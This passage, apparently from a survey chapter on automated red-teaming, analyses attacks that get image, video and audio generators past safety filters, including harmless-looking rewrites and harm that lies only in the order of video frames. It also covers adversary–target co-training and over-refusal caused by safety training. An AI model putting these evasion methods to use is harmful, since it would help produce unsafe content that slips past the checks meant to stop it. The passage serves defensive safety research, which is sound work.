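Two newer models failed nudity tests more often than their predecessors, according to EURweb's *OpenAI, Google AI Image Tools Fail Nudity Safety Tests*, which cites the website Startup Fortune. Google's Nano Banana 2.1 failed on 20.7% of attempts, up from 9.5% for Nano Banana 2, and OpenAI's GPT-Image-2.5-Flare failed on 7.8%, up from 3.3% for GPT-Image-2. The headline of Infobae's *Un método de ataque logró que ChatGPT generara desnudos en el 13%* (2026) attributes a 13% rate to ChatGPT, but that rate belongs to DALL·E 3, a model from 2023.

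The preprint supports the figures for the older models, 9.47% for Nano Banana 2 and 3.27% for GPT-Image-2. Both figures count an attempt as a success if people confirmed that at least one of three images was unsafe. The figures for the newer models, 20.7% and 7.8%, have weaker support because White Circle tested those models after finishing the original experiments, as Watson's *Forscher knacken Nacktbild-Sperren von OpenAI und Google* reports. EURweb says that one unsafe image in three counted as a success, but not whether people confirmed the images.

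If the new figures are the judge's raw rates, and people would confirm about the same share as before, the comparable rates would be roughly 12% for Nano Banana 2.1 and 5% for GPT-Image-2.5-Flare. Both would still be higher than their predecessors' rates, but by much less than a factor of two. The older OpenAI figure also rests on only about 16 prompts, which is 3.27% of the roughly 500 used to make the 1,500 images.

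White Circle offers two possible explanations, according to Watson. More capable models may be better at following unusual instructions, or developers may have put more effort into capabilities than into safeguards. The success rates are consistent with both explanations. They also don't show whether the prompt filter let more requests through, the model drew more nudity, or the image filter missed more of it. If White Circle ran a new search for each model, luck may also have contributed, because one search can find a better strategy than another by chance.

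By contrast, OpenAI reports that in its own test of the sexual category, a forbidden image would have reached the user for 1.04% of prompts with GPT-Image-2.5-Flare, compared with 2.07% for the previous version. But these percentages are consistent with two and four images from a set of only 193 prompts, and OpenAI itself finds no significant difference.

Both results could be right, because White Circle's search adapts to its target and may have found a weakness that OpenAI's fixed set of prompts doesn't cover.

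### What people find

Automated adversaries look for whatever their judges reward, but people can notice harm that nobody specified, as Mindgard's researcher did when a prompt for funny pictures produced violence. In *Adversarial Nibbler*, Quaye, Parrish and colleagues (2024) ran a public competition to collect such cases, asking for prompts that seem safe but lead to unsafe images.

A participant typed a prompt and saw up to 12 images from DALL·E 2 and four versions of Stable Diffusion, without knowing which model had made which image. The participant could then revise the prompt or submit a harmful image. Those who submitted an image explained how the prompt worked, what kind of harm the image showed, which group of people it targeted, if any, and how to reword the prompt so that it described the harm openly. The rewording helps developers by pairing a harmless-looking prompt with an explicit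 description of the same image.

Between July and October 2023, 214 people tried at least one prompt and 88 made a submission. The round produced more than 10,000 pairs of prompts and images with automatic safety labels, and about 1,500 of these also have detailed human labels. Five trained professional raters checked each submission. On test examples with known answers, they correctly judged the safety of 92% of the images but only 82% of the prompts.

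Quaye and colleagues argue that automated methods miss subtle or non-obvious harms. One of the competition's four categories was stereotypes and bias, which neither GenBreak nor White Circle's search tested for. A nudity detector cannot detect that a picture demeans a religious group, and a viewer may need to know the group to recognize the harm. Participants also chose their own subjects, so they could report failures for which no classifier existed.

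The prompts people find also have limits. A participant needed only one harmful image out of 12, so a submission shows that a failure can happen but gives little evidence of how often it does. Judging by website visits, most participants were probably in North America, and almost none were in Africa. The models are now old, and *RISE* notes that developers often block human-written prompts that used to work. Developers may get more lasting use from such a collection by using it to decide which kinds of harm their next judge should cover.

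### Repairing the prompt

A developer who has found a failing prompt can retrain the model, block the prompt or change it. DiSCO, a method by Zhang and colleagues, changes the prompt. It reverses the aim of the adversary's search by looking for words to add that make the image safe, and it needs only the system's outputs.

For each system, people first label 25 safe and 25 unsafe images that the system has generated. CLIP then compares each candidate image x̂ with samples of both groups. With the standard settings, a candidate's score is

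$$J = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\overline{\text{sim}}(\hat{x}, \text{safe}) - \tfrac{1}{2}\,\overline{\text{sim}}(\hat{x}, \text{unsafe})$$

where each bar denotes an average over eight reference images. If the average similarities are 0.70 and 0.60, the score is 0.05. An addition that changes them to 0.72 and 0.50 raises it to 0.11. A language model suggests the addition one token at a time, up to 12 tokens, and the search keeps the four best versions at every step.

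Zhang and colleagues tested prompts from four published attacks that target nudity. Averaged over four undefended models and four existing defences, DiSCO reduced the attack success rate from 32.9% to 18.8%. On the undefended models, the rates were:

| Model | Before repair | After repair |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 67.1% | 46.2% |
| Stable Diffusion 2.0 | 42.7% | 28.1% |
| Stable Diffusion 3 | 18.9% | 9.8% |
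| Flux | 40.7% | 22.1% |

Some of this improvement might have occurred without changing the prompts. DiSCO changes a prompt only after a detector has flagged its first image, and a second image from the same prompt might have been safe by chance. If every prompt failed 67.1% of the time on Stable Diffusion 1.4, redrawing the flagged images from fresh noise would reduce the rate to 45.0%, slightly below DiSCO's result. Redrawing would not help if each prompt either always or never failed. Real prompts fall between these two cases, so a fair test would compare DiSCO with redrawing from the unchanged prompt.

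Each repair takes a lot of computation because it requires 180 candidate images. Zhang and colleagues save time by generating them in only four steps each, for a total of 720 steps, about as many as 14 ordinary images take at 50 steps each. A customer of a commercial service usually can't choose the number of steps and would have to pay for 180 full images. The developer can store repaired prompts, but this helps only if somebody sends the same prompt again.

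Blocking the flagged image would take much less computation and would reduce the success rate, as measured by the detector, to zero. DiSCO instead provides a usable picture, which is worth more to someone whose innocent request went wrong than to someone trying to get nudity. Neither approach helps when the detector, NudeNet, misses an unsafe image. DiSCO then leaves the prompt unchanged, and the image counts as safe both before and after the repair because NudeNet is also used to count the failures.

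## Inappropriate video and sound

An image judge can assess a single picture, but a video judge has to assess a sequence, because individually acceptable frames can form an unacceptable clip. Sound also depends on context, since a scream on a rollercoaster means something different from a scream after a blow. An adversary for video or sound therefore needs a judge that assesses several seconds of material together. Such judges need more computation than image judges and are often less accurate.

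### Harm in the order of the frames

The order of two pictures can change what a short clip shows. For example, one picture might show a car close to a standing cyclist, and the other the cyclist lying on the road beside the car. If the picture of the standing cyclist comes first, the clip shows a collision. If it comes second, the clip shows the cyclist getting up after a fall.

A developer can reuse an image judge for video by applying it to several frames and blocking the clip if any of them looks unsafe. Companies don't disclose their own checks, so the researchers behind *The Temporal Moderation Gap* built one of this kind from open-source parts. If s(f_t) is the judge's score for frame t, and the check covers all T frames, the clip's score is

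$$b(V) = \max_{1 \le t \le T} s(f_t)$$

Shuffling the frames doesn't change the maximum, so if the check accepts the harmless order, it must also accept the harmful one, whatever threshold the developer chooses. The same is true of any video checker that pools its frames without regard to order. Real video models may take some account of order, but it made almost no difference to X-CLIP, one that the researchers tested. When they shuffled the frames of 168 real clips of people in action, its average score for how well a clip matched its description went from 0.2429 to 0.2430.

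Checkers that read only a sample of the frames have a second weakness, because they can skip an unsafe frame. The study's checker read 8 of 97 frames and passed 107 clips that a video judge had flagged as harmful. It had skipped an unsafe frame in 35 of them. Reading all 97 frames would take about 12 times as much checking and would still miss the other 72, in which every frame passed. A much more capable image judge helped only a little, flagging 7 of 29 such clips when it checked them one frame at a time.

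To test whether people see harm in these clips, the researchers showed 61 of the clips that had got through and 64 harmless ones to 110 participants. Each participant saw the material in only one form.

| What participants saw | Harmful clips they would block | Harmless clips they would block |
|---|---|---|
| Video in its normal order | 70.6% | 5.0% |
| Eight still frames | 59.8% | 4.6% |
| Shuffled video | 16.0% | 4.6% |
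| Reversed video | 12.9% | 5.0% |
| One frame | 9.8% | 4.6% |

The reversed videos are the most informative because they move smoothly. In a shuffled video, people might miss the harm just because the action is hard to follow. The table can't show how common such clips are, because the researchers chose clips that had fooled the checker.

How often harmful clips get through depends heavily on the request. The study took 123 requests from T2VSafetyBench, a safety benchmark for video models. In 52 of them, the harmful action unfolds in stages that look innocent separately. For 32.7% of these requests, the benchmark's own prompt, used without rewording, produced a harmful clip that passed the checker within four tries. In the other 71, the harm depends on a connection between the things shown, and the benchmark's prompts never produced a harmful clip that passed the checker.

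### What each test costs

Testing a candidate prompt requires generating at least one video and having the judge examine several of its frames. The same study also searched for prompts that the checker would miss. It tried 13 candidates per request and generated two videos for each, so 123 requests took roughly 3,200 videos. Because this takes so much computation, researchers are tempted to score each candidate on a single video, but then the score depends heavily on chance.

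A video model starts from random noise determined by a number called the seed. For 32% of the requests, two seeds gave different results. Suppose 13 prompts each succeed on 7.5% of videos. A search that makes one video from each prompt and keeps the best will find a success 64% of the time. If the researcher reports the result from that same video, the success rate will appear to be 64%, even though the chosen prompt will succeed on only 7.5% of new videos.

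Something like this happened in the study's first run, where the search seemed to succeed for 46.7% of requests, against 11.7% for the unmodified prompts. On new seeds, the rates were 7.5% and 5.3%, respectively. The exact size of the inflation is uncertain because the first run covered only 60 of the requests, but choosing prompts on one set of seeds and reporting results on another avoids the problem.

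With four new seeds per prompt, the search succeeded at least once for 21.1% of requests, compared with 13.8% for the unmodified prompts. The difference was not statistically significant, and the researchers conclude that nobody needs clever prompts to expose this weakness. That conclusion is fair, but a larger test might well find that the search has a real advantage, because it succeeded on 18 of the 27 requests where only one method did.

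Judges that can read motion are still far from perfect. The study used one that reads eight frames in order, and tested it on each harmful clip and a shuffled copy. The judge separated originals from copies with an AUC of 0.74, which means that a randomly chosen original would outscore a randomly chosen shuffled copy 74% of the time. Participants' ratings reached 0.84, and guessing would give 0.50. An adversary that trains against such a judge will have many errors to exploit.

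### TEAR

*TEAR* (He, Hou and colleagues, 2025) trains an adversary specifically for video. It assumes that a developer is auditing its own model before release and can use other models to judge prompts and videos. The adversary looks for prompts that a text judge rates as safe but that lead to videos a video judge rates as unsafe.

Training has two stages. First, the researchers collected descriptions of harmful scenes, called seed prompts, and had a language model rewrite each one in harmless-looking language. They kept a rewrite only if the text judge passed it and the resulting video was unsafe. They then fine-tuned a Llama 3 model to turn seed prompts into such rewrites.

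The second stage is reinforcement learning on the target model's videos. In simplified notation, the reward for a prompt x, written from a seed q and producing a video y, is

$$R = \alpha_1\big(1 - t(x)\big) + \alpha_2\,\frac{r(x)+1}{2} + \min\big(\beta_v,\; m(q,y) + c(y)\big)$$

The first two terms score the prompt, where t(x) is a toxicity classifier's score and r(x) is the prompt's similarity to good examples from the first stage. The last term scores the video, where m(q, y) measures how well it matches the original seed and c(y) measures how coherent it is from one moment to the next. β_v caps the video's contribution to the reward, so once a video reaches the cap, the adversary can raise its reward only by improving the prompt. A KL penalty keeps the adversary close to the fine-tuned model from the first stage.

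These terms reward the adversary for recreating a scene that somebody has already described as harmful, and none of them scores the video's harmfulness directly. The developer therefore doesn't have to rely on a weak harm judge during training, but the adversary gets no extra reward for finding a kind of harm that the seeds don't mention.

After training, TEAR refines its prompts. Qwen3-VL, a model that can process video, receives the prompt, the video and the judges' scores, explanations and suggestions. It revises the prompt, the target model makes a new video, and the cycle repeats. Before any refinement, success rates ranged from 57% to 71% across the target models. They rose quickly over the first three rounds and reached 83% to 95% after eight, so much of TEAR's performance comes from revising each prompt at test time.

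The tests used 390 seeds, 65 in each of six categories: violence, gore, self-harm, pornography, illegal activity and disturbing content. GPT-4o judged the videos. The table compares TEAR with FLIRT, ART and the prompts from T2VSafetyBench on two open models. He and colleagues adapted FLIRT and ART, both adversaries for image models, to video.

| Method | Success on Hunyuan-Video | Success on Wan 2.2 | Hunyuan-Video prompts that passed Llama Guard |
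|---|---|---|---|
| TEAR | 82.3% | 80.5% | 95.6% |
| FLIRT | 57.2% | 56.4% | 51.9% |
| ART | 52.6% | 49.7% | 92.7% |
| T2VSafetyBench | 40.8% | 37.2% | 54.0% |

These success rates count every unsafe video, even if a text judge would have flagged the prompt. Counting only prompts that pass all three of the study's text judges would widen the gap. On Hunyuan-Video, FLIRT's rate would then be at most 51.4%, because one judge flagged the other 48.6% of its prompts. TEAR's would be at least 71.1%, even if each judge flagged different prompts.

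On pornography seeds, TEAR's success rate was far below its average. It succeeded with 29 of 65 (45%) on Hunyuan-Video and 27 (42%) on Wan 2.2, compared with about 90% and 88% of the other seeds.

He and colleagues also tested three commercial services: Google's Veo 3.1, MiniMax's Hailuo 2.3 and Luma's Ray 2. They report rates of 85% or more in most categories but below 80% for pornography. The rates were slightly lower on Ray 2 than on the other two services. Their headline claim of more than 80% covers four of the five models they tested, and Ray 2 is the most likely exception.

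They suspect that Ray 2 did better because it follows prompts less closely. Letting the model take more steps to generate each video also raised TEAR's success rate, up to about 50 steps, probably because better image quality made it easier for the judge to see what was happening. A developer who compares two video models with this test could therefore mistake the less capable one for the safer one.

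GPT-4o both supplied feedback for refining the prompts and judged whether they succeeded, and each revision gave the target another chance to fail by luck. The transfer results make luck a less likely explanation. When prompts that TEAR had developed on one model were used to generate new videos with another, they succeeded 76.4% of the time on average, and between 68.5% and 82.6% for individual pairs. Transfer doesn't rule out consistent errors by GPT-4o, since it would repeat those on every model.

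The results also don't show how much of the harm comes from the order of events. A gory video counts as a success even if any single frame would have revealed the gore. To measure this, He and colleagues would have to run a frame-by-frame checker on the successful videos and report how many passed.

### Sounds without words

Text-to-audio models generate sound effects and scenes, such as rain on a roof or a crowd in a station, from a written description. Their output may contain no intelligible words, so a transcript can't always show a judge whether it is inappropriate. *TTA-Bench* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) defines toxic audio as sound that expresses aggression, discomfort or socially inappropriate behaviour, even without explicit language. It has 300 prompts meant to elicit such audio, in five categories: hate, violence and self-harm, sexual content, shocking content, and illegal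 activity. Half were adapted from prompts for testing image models, because there was no earlier collection for sound. People rated how toxic the results were.

In *AudioGuard*, Kang, Fang and Li (2026) drew up a broader list of harms from the published rules of more than 20 audio platforms. Besides harmful words and sounds, the list includes imitating a real person's voice without permission, and combinations of voice and content, such as sexual words in a child's voice. Neither a transcript nor an analysis of the voice is enough alone to detect these combinations, because the violation depends on both the words and the voice.

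Context can also make an alarming sound acceptable. Kang and colleagues built a set of harmless clips that a judge that ignores context would flag, including sirens in films and sensitive words in educational recordings. An adversary rewarded by such a judge could earn high rewards by asking for harmless film sirens.

Kang and colleagues propose checking audio with a system in three parts. One detects sounds and types of voice, another checks a transcript, and the third combines the findings according to the service's rules. They argue that asking one large audio model to judge everything is expensive, sensitive to the wording of the question, and too reliant on rules meant for text. They report about 15% better accuracy than Gemini 3 at nearly half the delay.

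### AUTEUR

Like TEAR, *AUTEUR* combines a trained adversary with refinement, but it targets sound-effect generators. It assumes an auditor who can send prompts, see whether a text filter accepts them and hear the results, but cannot access the generator's weights.

The adversary is a fine-tuned Mistral model with 7 billion parameters. It receives a description of a target sound and a category of harm, and fills in a plan with separate fields for the main sound, the situation and other audible details, and the qualities of any voice. A program turns these fields into a prompt. Keeping the fields separate lets a later revision change one part of the scene without altering the rest.

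Supervised training used example plans that an AI system had written and people had reviewed. In reinforcement learning, the adversary writes four plans for the same target sound, and the training program compares each plan's reward with the average of the other three. The reward for an audio clip is

$$R = 0.8\,H + 0.1\,F_{\text{scene}} + 0.1\,F_{\text{voice}}$$

H is a weighted average of two audio models' harmfulness scores. The F terms measure how well the clip matches the events and the voice in the target description. The reward is 0.82 for a clip with a harmfulness of 0.9 and fidelity scores of 0.5, but 0.28 for a perfectly faithful clip with a harmfulness of 0.1. If the filter rejects the prompt, the reward is zero.

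This stage lasted only 27 updates. If each update used one target sound, as in the published algorithm, the adversary learned from just 108 plans.

At test time, a model called Audio Flamingo 3 evaluates each clip twice. The first time, it rates how harmful the clip is and names the category without access to the prompt, so a menacing prompt can't influence the result. The second time, it compares the clip with the description and lists what is missing or wrong. The adversary uses this list to revise the situation and the voice up to 20 times, but it must keep the main sound.

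Another model, Qwen2-Audio, then judges the selected clip. A case counts as a success only if both Qwen2-Audio and Audio Flamingo 3 rate the clip as harmful and Audio Flamingo 3 assigns it to the intended category. This is stricter than TEAR's count because Qwen2-Audio played no part in the search. But the evaluation isn't fully independent, because Audio Flamingo 3 also contributed to the reward in training, and most of the harmfulness score came from Qwen3-Omni, which is from the same model family as Qwen2-Audio.

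The researchers compared AUTEUR with FLIRT and PGJ, another method borrowed from image models. They ran these baselines only on the two open generators, AudioLDM and TangoFlux, and not on the commercial services, Kling and ElevenLabs.

| Target | AUTEUR | FLIRT | PGJ | AUTEUR's average attempts per case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AudioLDM | 71.9% | 60.6% | 43.1% | 8.74 |
| TangoFlux | 79.4% | 68.8% | 69.4% | 7.56 |
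| Kling | 95.6% | – | – | 2.39 |
| ElevenLabs | 73.8% | – | – | 5.16 |

The percentages are consistent with 160 test cases per target. If there were 160, AUTEUR beat the better baseline by 18 cases on AudioLDM and 16 on TangoFlux, a modest lead.

Ten students from the researchers' own laboratory also listened to the clips from the two open generators. They agreed with the automated verdicts on 88.9% of all clips but confirmed only 86% of the successes. Applying that share to both generators would lower AUTEUR's rates to about 62% on AudioLDM and 68% on TangoFlux. The students could see the target description while judging, which may have led them to hear what it mentioned. The 95.6% for Kling had no human check.

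Tests with parts of the method removed help explain the results. The full method succeeded in 75.6% of cases across the two open generators.

| Version | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Full method | 75.6% |
| Without supervised training | 65.6% |
| Without reinforcement learning | 63.1% |
| Prompts without the scene description | 59.3% |
| Prompts without the voice description | 35.3% |

FLIRT, which involves no training, reached 64.7% on the same cases, so without reinforcement learning AUTEUR would have done no better. The effect of reinforcement learning is surprisingly large for 27 updates, and the experiment would be worth repeating with new training runs.

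Removing the voice description more than halved the success rate. Much of what makes a sound disturbing may come from human voices. But the judges may also rate any distressed voice as harmful, including one a film-maker might legitimately want, because it is hard to tell the difference from a ten-second clip without its surrounding story.

The transfer tests suggest that the 95.6% success rate on Kling is due more to Kling's weakness than to the adversary's skill. Prompts developed on AudioLDM or TangoFlux succeeded on Kling nearly 79% of the time without adaptation, and Kling's filter had accepted almost 99% of the first prompts written for it. Prompts developed on Kling succeeded only 57.5% of the time on TangoFlux and 45.0% on AudioLDM. Between the two open generators, prompts from AudioLDM, the harder target, transferred better (66.9%) than prompts from TangoFlux (51.2%). A developer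 with limited access to a commercial service might therefore benefit from searching for prompts on a difficult open model first.

The researchers acknowledge two main limits. They tested only ten-second clips, so the results don't cover harm that builds up over a longer recording. Each search also keeps its original main sound, so it explores variations on one event, and trying a different event requires a new plan. The tests covered four of TTA-Bench's five categories, leaving out sexual content. The average time per successful attack was 533 seconds, so collecting 100 successes one after another would take about 15 hours.

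### Speech, music and video with sound

A speech system reads out words the user supplies, so the harm may be in the words themselves. In *Synthetic Voices, Real Threats*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) got commercial speech systems to read out harmful text that the systems had mostly refused.

Researchers have paid much less attention to adversaries for music generators. A song can combine the problems of speech and sound effects, since the lyrics may be harmful by themselves and the singer's delivery can change their meaning. An adversary would also need a more consistent judge than the music judges described earlier.

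Work on video with sound is further along but relies mainly on fixed tests. *Multi2AV-Safety* is a benchmark of 11,024 harmful requests for generators that accept a mixture of text, images, audio and video. In 1,450 of them, the inputs are harmful only in combination. In another 7,224, only some of the inputs are harmful on their own.

Three experts judged the resulting clips. The requests succeeded 91.7% of the time on LTX-2, 78.8% on daVinci-MagiHuman, 73.2% on MiniMax-H3 and 34.0% on Seedance 2.0, a commercial service with its own safeguards. The daVinci-MagiHuman figure excludes requests that include a video. On Seedance, disguised requests succeeded 35% to 45% of the time, compared with 31% for direct ones. Direct requests worked best on the other three. Disguising a request can get it past a filter, but it also makes the harmful content less likely to appear. On a poorly guarded generator,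 an adversary rewarded for subtle prompts may therefore find fewer failures than would be found with a simple list of direct requests.

Harmless inputs can also hide a harmful one from a filter. When the researchers gradually added harmless inputs to a harmful one, the share of requests that one safety model caught fell from 79% to 60%, and the share another caught fell from 73% to 56%. A search that changes only the prompt text would miss this weakness, because the text might stay the same throughout.

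Judging the output is again the main obstacle to training an adversary on such generators. The three experts were unanimous on 96.3% of the clips, while three AI judges were unanimous on only 62.3%. Disagreement among people is part of the difficulty with still images, but the trained experts rarely disagreed about these clips.

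## Training the adversary and the target together

A developer who knows which prompts make the target fail can, for example, block each prompt or add a rule against the trick it uses. The developer can also retrain the target on those prompts, paired with good outputs. A more ambitious approach is co-training, in which the adversary and the target learn against each other, and the adversary searches for new failures after every repair.

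Patching is the quickest option. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes using reinforcement learning to discover and patch weaknesses in a browser agent before outsiders exploit them. But a patch may cover little more than the prompts that led to it. Suppose 10,000 prompts make an image model drop letters from long words, and the adversary has found 50 of them. Blocking those 50 leaves 9,950 that still cause the error. Retraining on the 50 could fix most of the rest if the target learns to spell long words in general, but the target could also learn only the words in those 50 prompts. The developer has to search again to find out which happened, and co-training makes that search part of training.

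### Retraining in rounds

Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, used a system meant to continue short stories without injuring any character to test retraining. A language model proposed the next sentence, and a classifier rejected proposals that seemed to describe an injury. In the first of three rounds, contractors wrote descriptions of injuries that the classifier missed. In the second, GPT-3 paraphrased their examples. In the third, the contractors wrote more with a tool that highlighted influential words and suggested replacements. The researchers retrained the classifier after each round on all the data collected so far.

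Retraining doubled the average time a contractor needed to find a new failure with the tool, from 13 to 26 minutes. Without the tool, the time rose from 20 to 44 minutes. The remaining failures were also less severe. These improvements did not show up on ordinary story text, where the classifier missed 2 of 2,447 injuries both before and after retraining. A contractor with the tool could still find a failure in under half an hour on average, and the contractors measured the improvements with the same kind of attack that had supplied the last round of training data.

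In that project, people did most of the searching. *MART* (Ge, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) replaced them with an adversary that also retrained in every round. Both models started from the 65-billion-parameter version of Meta's LLaMA. The adversary received a prompt that had worked and learned to write a similar one that also worked. The target learned from its own answers to the adversary's prompts, but only those that passed separate thresholds for safety and helpfulness. In one example, a flat refusal scored 0.91 for safety but only 0.27 for helpfulness, so it did not enter the training data. An answer that turned a question about avoiding taxes into advice on legal savings entered the training data because it scored 0.91 for safety and 0.85 for helpfulness.

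After four rounds, the rate of unsafe replies had fallen by up to 84.7% when a reward model scored them, but by 53.7% when people did. Reward models also selected the answers used to train the target, so the target may partly have learned to write answers that they score highly. By the last round, the target's safety on the adversary's prompts had almost stopped changing, and Ge and colleagues had to sample several answers per prompt to collect enough training data.

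### The minimax objective

Co-training gives the two models opposite aims. In the notation used earlier, where θ stands for the adversary's parameters, φ for the target's and s(x, y) for the judge's score, the objective is

$$\min_{\phi}\,\max_{\theta}\;\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_\theta}\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p_\phi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[s(x,y)\big]$$

The adversary searches for the prompts with the worst expected outputs, and training adjusts the target to make that worst case as mild as possible. Because the target's parameters change along with the adversary's, a prompt that scored highly early in training may score zero later.

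As written, the objective has a useless solution. A chatbot that refuses every request never says anything harmful, and an image model that always returns a blank picture never misspells a sign. Either would bring the score to zero. The target therefore needs a second reward for useful outputs on ordinary prompts:

$$\min_{\phi}\Big\{\max_{\theta}\;\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_\theta,\;y\sim p_\phi}\big[s(x,y)\big]\;-\;\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D,\;y\sim p_\phi}\big[u(x,y)\big]\Big\}$$

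D is a set of ordinary requests, u(x, y) is an output's usefulness from 0 to 1, and λ is the weight on usefulness. Suppose a target fails on 2% of the adversary's prompts and has an average usefulness of 0.95. With λ at 0.1, its total is 0.02 − 0.095 = −0.075. A target that refuses everything gets 0, which is worse because the target is trained to minimise the total. If λ were below about 0.021, refusing everything would give the lower total.

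Safety training can make a real model stop answering harmless requests as well as harmful ones. Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, applied an existing safety-training method called LLM-LAT to an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. The training removed nearly all harmful replies, but the share of harmless requests that the model answered fell from 92.4% to 0.4%.

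### A game with two styles

A small game shows what the two models should do and why training may not lead them to do it. The adversary chooses between two styles of prompt, and the target can guard against only one of them at a time. The table gives the share of prompts that cause a failure.

| | Target guards against style A | Target guards against style B |
|---|---|---|
| Adversary uses style A | 10% | 60% |
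| Adversary uses style B | 40% | 10% |

No fixed pair of choices is stable. If the target always guards against A, the adversary does best with B, and the target then does better by guarding against B. Each side therefore has to mix its choices so that the other gains nothing by switching.

If the adversary uses style A with probability p and style B otherwise, the target fails at a rate of 0.1p + 0.4(1 − p) when it guards against A and 0.6p + 0.1(1 − p) when it guards against B. These rates are equal when p = 0.375. If the target guards against A with probability q and against B otherwise, style A succeeds at a rate of 0.1q + 0.6(1 − q) and style B at 0.4q + 0.1(1 − q). These are equal when q = 0.625. At this equilibrium, the target fails 28.75% of the time.

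The adversary uses its more damaging style only 37.5% of the time, because the target guards against it more often. The target also benefits from mixing its defenses, because if it always guarded against A, an adversary that noticed would succeed 40% of the time.

Suppose the two sides take turns, each making the best reply to the other's last move. The target guards against A, so the adversary switches to B and succeeds 40% of the time. The target then guards against B, and the rate drops to 10%. The adversary returns to A and succeeds 60% of the time. The target guards against A again, the rate drops to 10%, and the cycle repeats forever. A developer who measures failures just after each repair will always see 10%, although the average over the cycle is 30%.

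Small training steps reduce these swings, but the models can still circle the equilibrium. A better method has each side respond to the average of the other's past behavior. In a game like this one, where one side's gain is the other's loss, those averages approach the equilibrium. Keeping old attacks in the training data, or training the adversary against several versions of the target, serves a similar purpose.

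### One model on both sides

Self-RedTeam, by Liu and colleagues, uses a single language model as both adversary and target. As the adversary, the model rewrites a plain request to disguise its intent, and as the target, it replies to the rewritten request. In both roles, it generates private reasoning before its answer. Training updates the model in both roles during these exchanges, instead of collecting a batch of attacks and retraining later.

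Half of the 26,000 starting requests are harmless. The adversary has to preserve the intent of each request, so its rewrites of the harmless ones look suspicious but remain harmless. The target earns a reward for refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones, and the adversary earns a reward when the target does the opposite. The adversary therefore gains by tricking the target into refusing a harmless request, which discourages the target from refusing everything.

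Liu and colleagues also prove a safety guarantee for an idealised version of the game. A judge scores each exchange from −1 to 1, with harmful replies below 0 and a plain refusal at exactly 0. At equilibrium, neither side can gain by changing its behaviour alone. The target could score 0 by refusing everything, so its average score must be at least 0. The adversary could switch to any single prompt, so no prompt can score below that average, and every prompt therefore scores at least 0.

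The guarantee depends on the target having a reply that is always safe. The two-style game also has an equilibrium, but its failure rate is still 28.75% because neither guard stops both styles. The guarantee covers only what the judge counts as safe, and real training may not reach an equilibrium. Self-RedTeam's rewards also include terms that the idealised game leaves out.

The table gives experimental results for a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model. "Fixed attacks" means that only the target trained, on an unchanging set of attacks. WildJailbreak and DAN are collections of adversarial prompts, and XSTest contains harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. The last column shows how often a judge preferred the model's answers to GPT-4o's on ordinary tasks.

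| Training | Harmful replies, WildJailbreak | Harmful replies, DAN | Harmless requests answered, XSTest | Preferred to GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74.2% | 21.7% | 95.6% | 36.9% |
| Fixed attacks | 51.4% | 12.2% | 96.8% | 22.5% |
| Self-play | 27.2% | 4.0% | 97.1% | 21.0% |
| Fixed attacks and ordinary examples | 50.5% | 10.4% | 96.9% | 35.5% |
| Self-play and ordinary examples | 37.2% | 10.6% | 96.3% | 38.1% |

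Self-play reduced harmful replies much more than training on fixed attacks did, but the quality of the model's ordinary answers fell sharply. The model still answered 97% of the harmless requests, so a developer who checked only for refusals would have missed the drop. Adding ordinary question-and-answer examples to the training restored the quality but made the model somewhat less safe, and self-play lost its advantage on DAN.

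Self-play also kept the attacks more varied. When only the adversary trained, 86.3% of its attacks used the same tactic, but under self-play no tactic accounted for more than 30%.

### Two models taking turns

Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Attack and Defend*, train separate adversary and target models with a method called AdvGRPO. It updates one model for ten steps, then the other for ten. GPT-4.1 is the judge. The adversary's reward depends on how harmful the target's reply is and on whether the prompt is coherent and pursues the goal. The target is rewarded for safe replies to attacks and useful replies to harmless requests. AdvGRPO standardises each kind of reward before adding them up, so that rewards that vary a lot don't outweigh those that vary little.

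The adversary trains alone first. When both models start from scratch, the target quickly dominates because deflecting weak attacks is easier than inventing strong ones, and then neither model has much to learn from. Removing the adversary's own refusals doesn't prepare it enough. An uncensored 14-billion-parameter model succeeded against GPT-4.1 on 22.5% of requests with a single prompt, while a trained adversary of the same size succeeded on 79.1%.

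The next table compares the original 7-billion-parameter target with four co-trained versions of it. AdvGame is another co-training method with separate models, which learn from comparisons between outputs. HarmBench serves here as a set of harmful requests.

| Target | Harmful replies, HarmBench | Harmful replies, WildJailbreak | Harmful replies, DAN | Harmless requests answered, XSTest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
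| Original | 18.8% | 85.9% | 39.3% | 95.6% |
| Self-RedTeam | 16.8% | 41.1% | 36.6% | 82.8% |
| AdvGame | 4.7% | 8.5% | 10.3% | 81.2% |
| AdvGRPO, 7-billion adversary | 8.1% | 31.7% | 25.7% | 95.6% |
| AdvGRPO, 14-billion adversary | 4.7% | 21.2% | 24.0% | 93.6% |

AdvGame produced the safest target, but that target answered the fewest harmless requests on XSTest. The stronger AdvGRPO adversary produced a safer target than the weaker one, but that safer target answered only 88.8% of the harmless requests from WildJailbreak, compared with 99.2% for the original target.

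The ranking of methods in the table is less certain than it looks. Bullwinkel and colleagues took the Self-RedTeam and AdvGame figures from the AdvGame paper. For a Self-RedTeam target of the same size, Liu and colleagues report 22.2% harmful replies on DAN and 96.0% of harmless requests answered, compared with 36.6% and 82.8% in the AdvGame paper. The two papers may have tested different versions.

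Chance also has a large effect on co-training. Without the adversary's head start, the rate of harmful replies on WildJailbreak averaged 32.1% over three runs, compared with 21.8% with it. The standard deviation without the head start was 16.9 points, so the head start probably helps, but three runs that vary this much are too few to show by how much.

AdvGRPO's adversary still narrowed to a few ways of framing its requests, despite two techniques for keeping its word choice less predictable. This fits Tava's finding that an adapting target delays the narrowing but does not prevent it. Self-RedTeam's attacks were more varied, possibly because it rewards the adversary for staying faithful to thousands of different requests, half of them harmless.

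### GPT-Red

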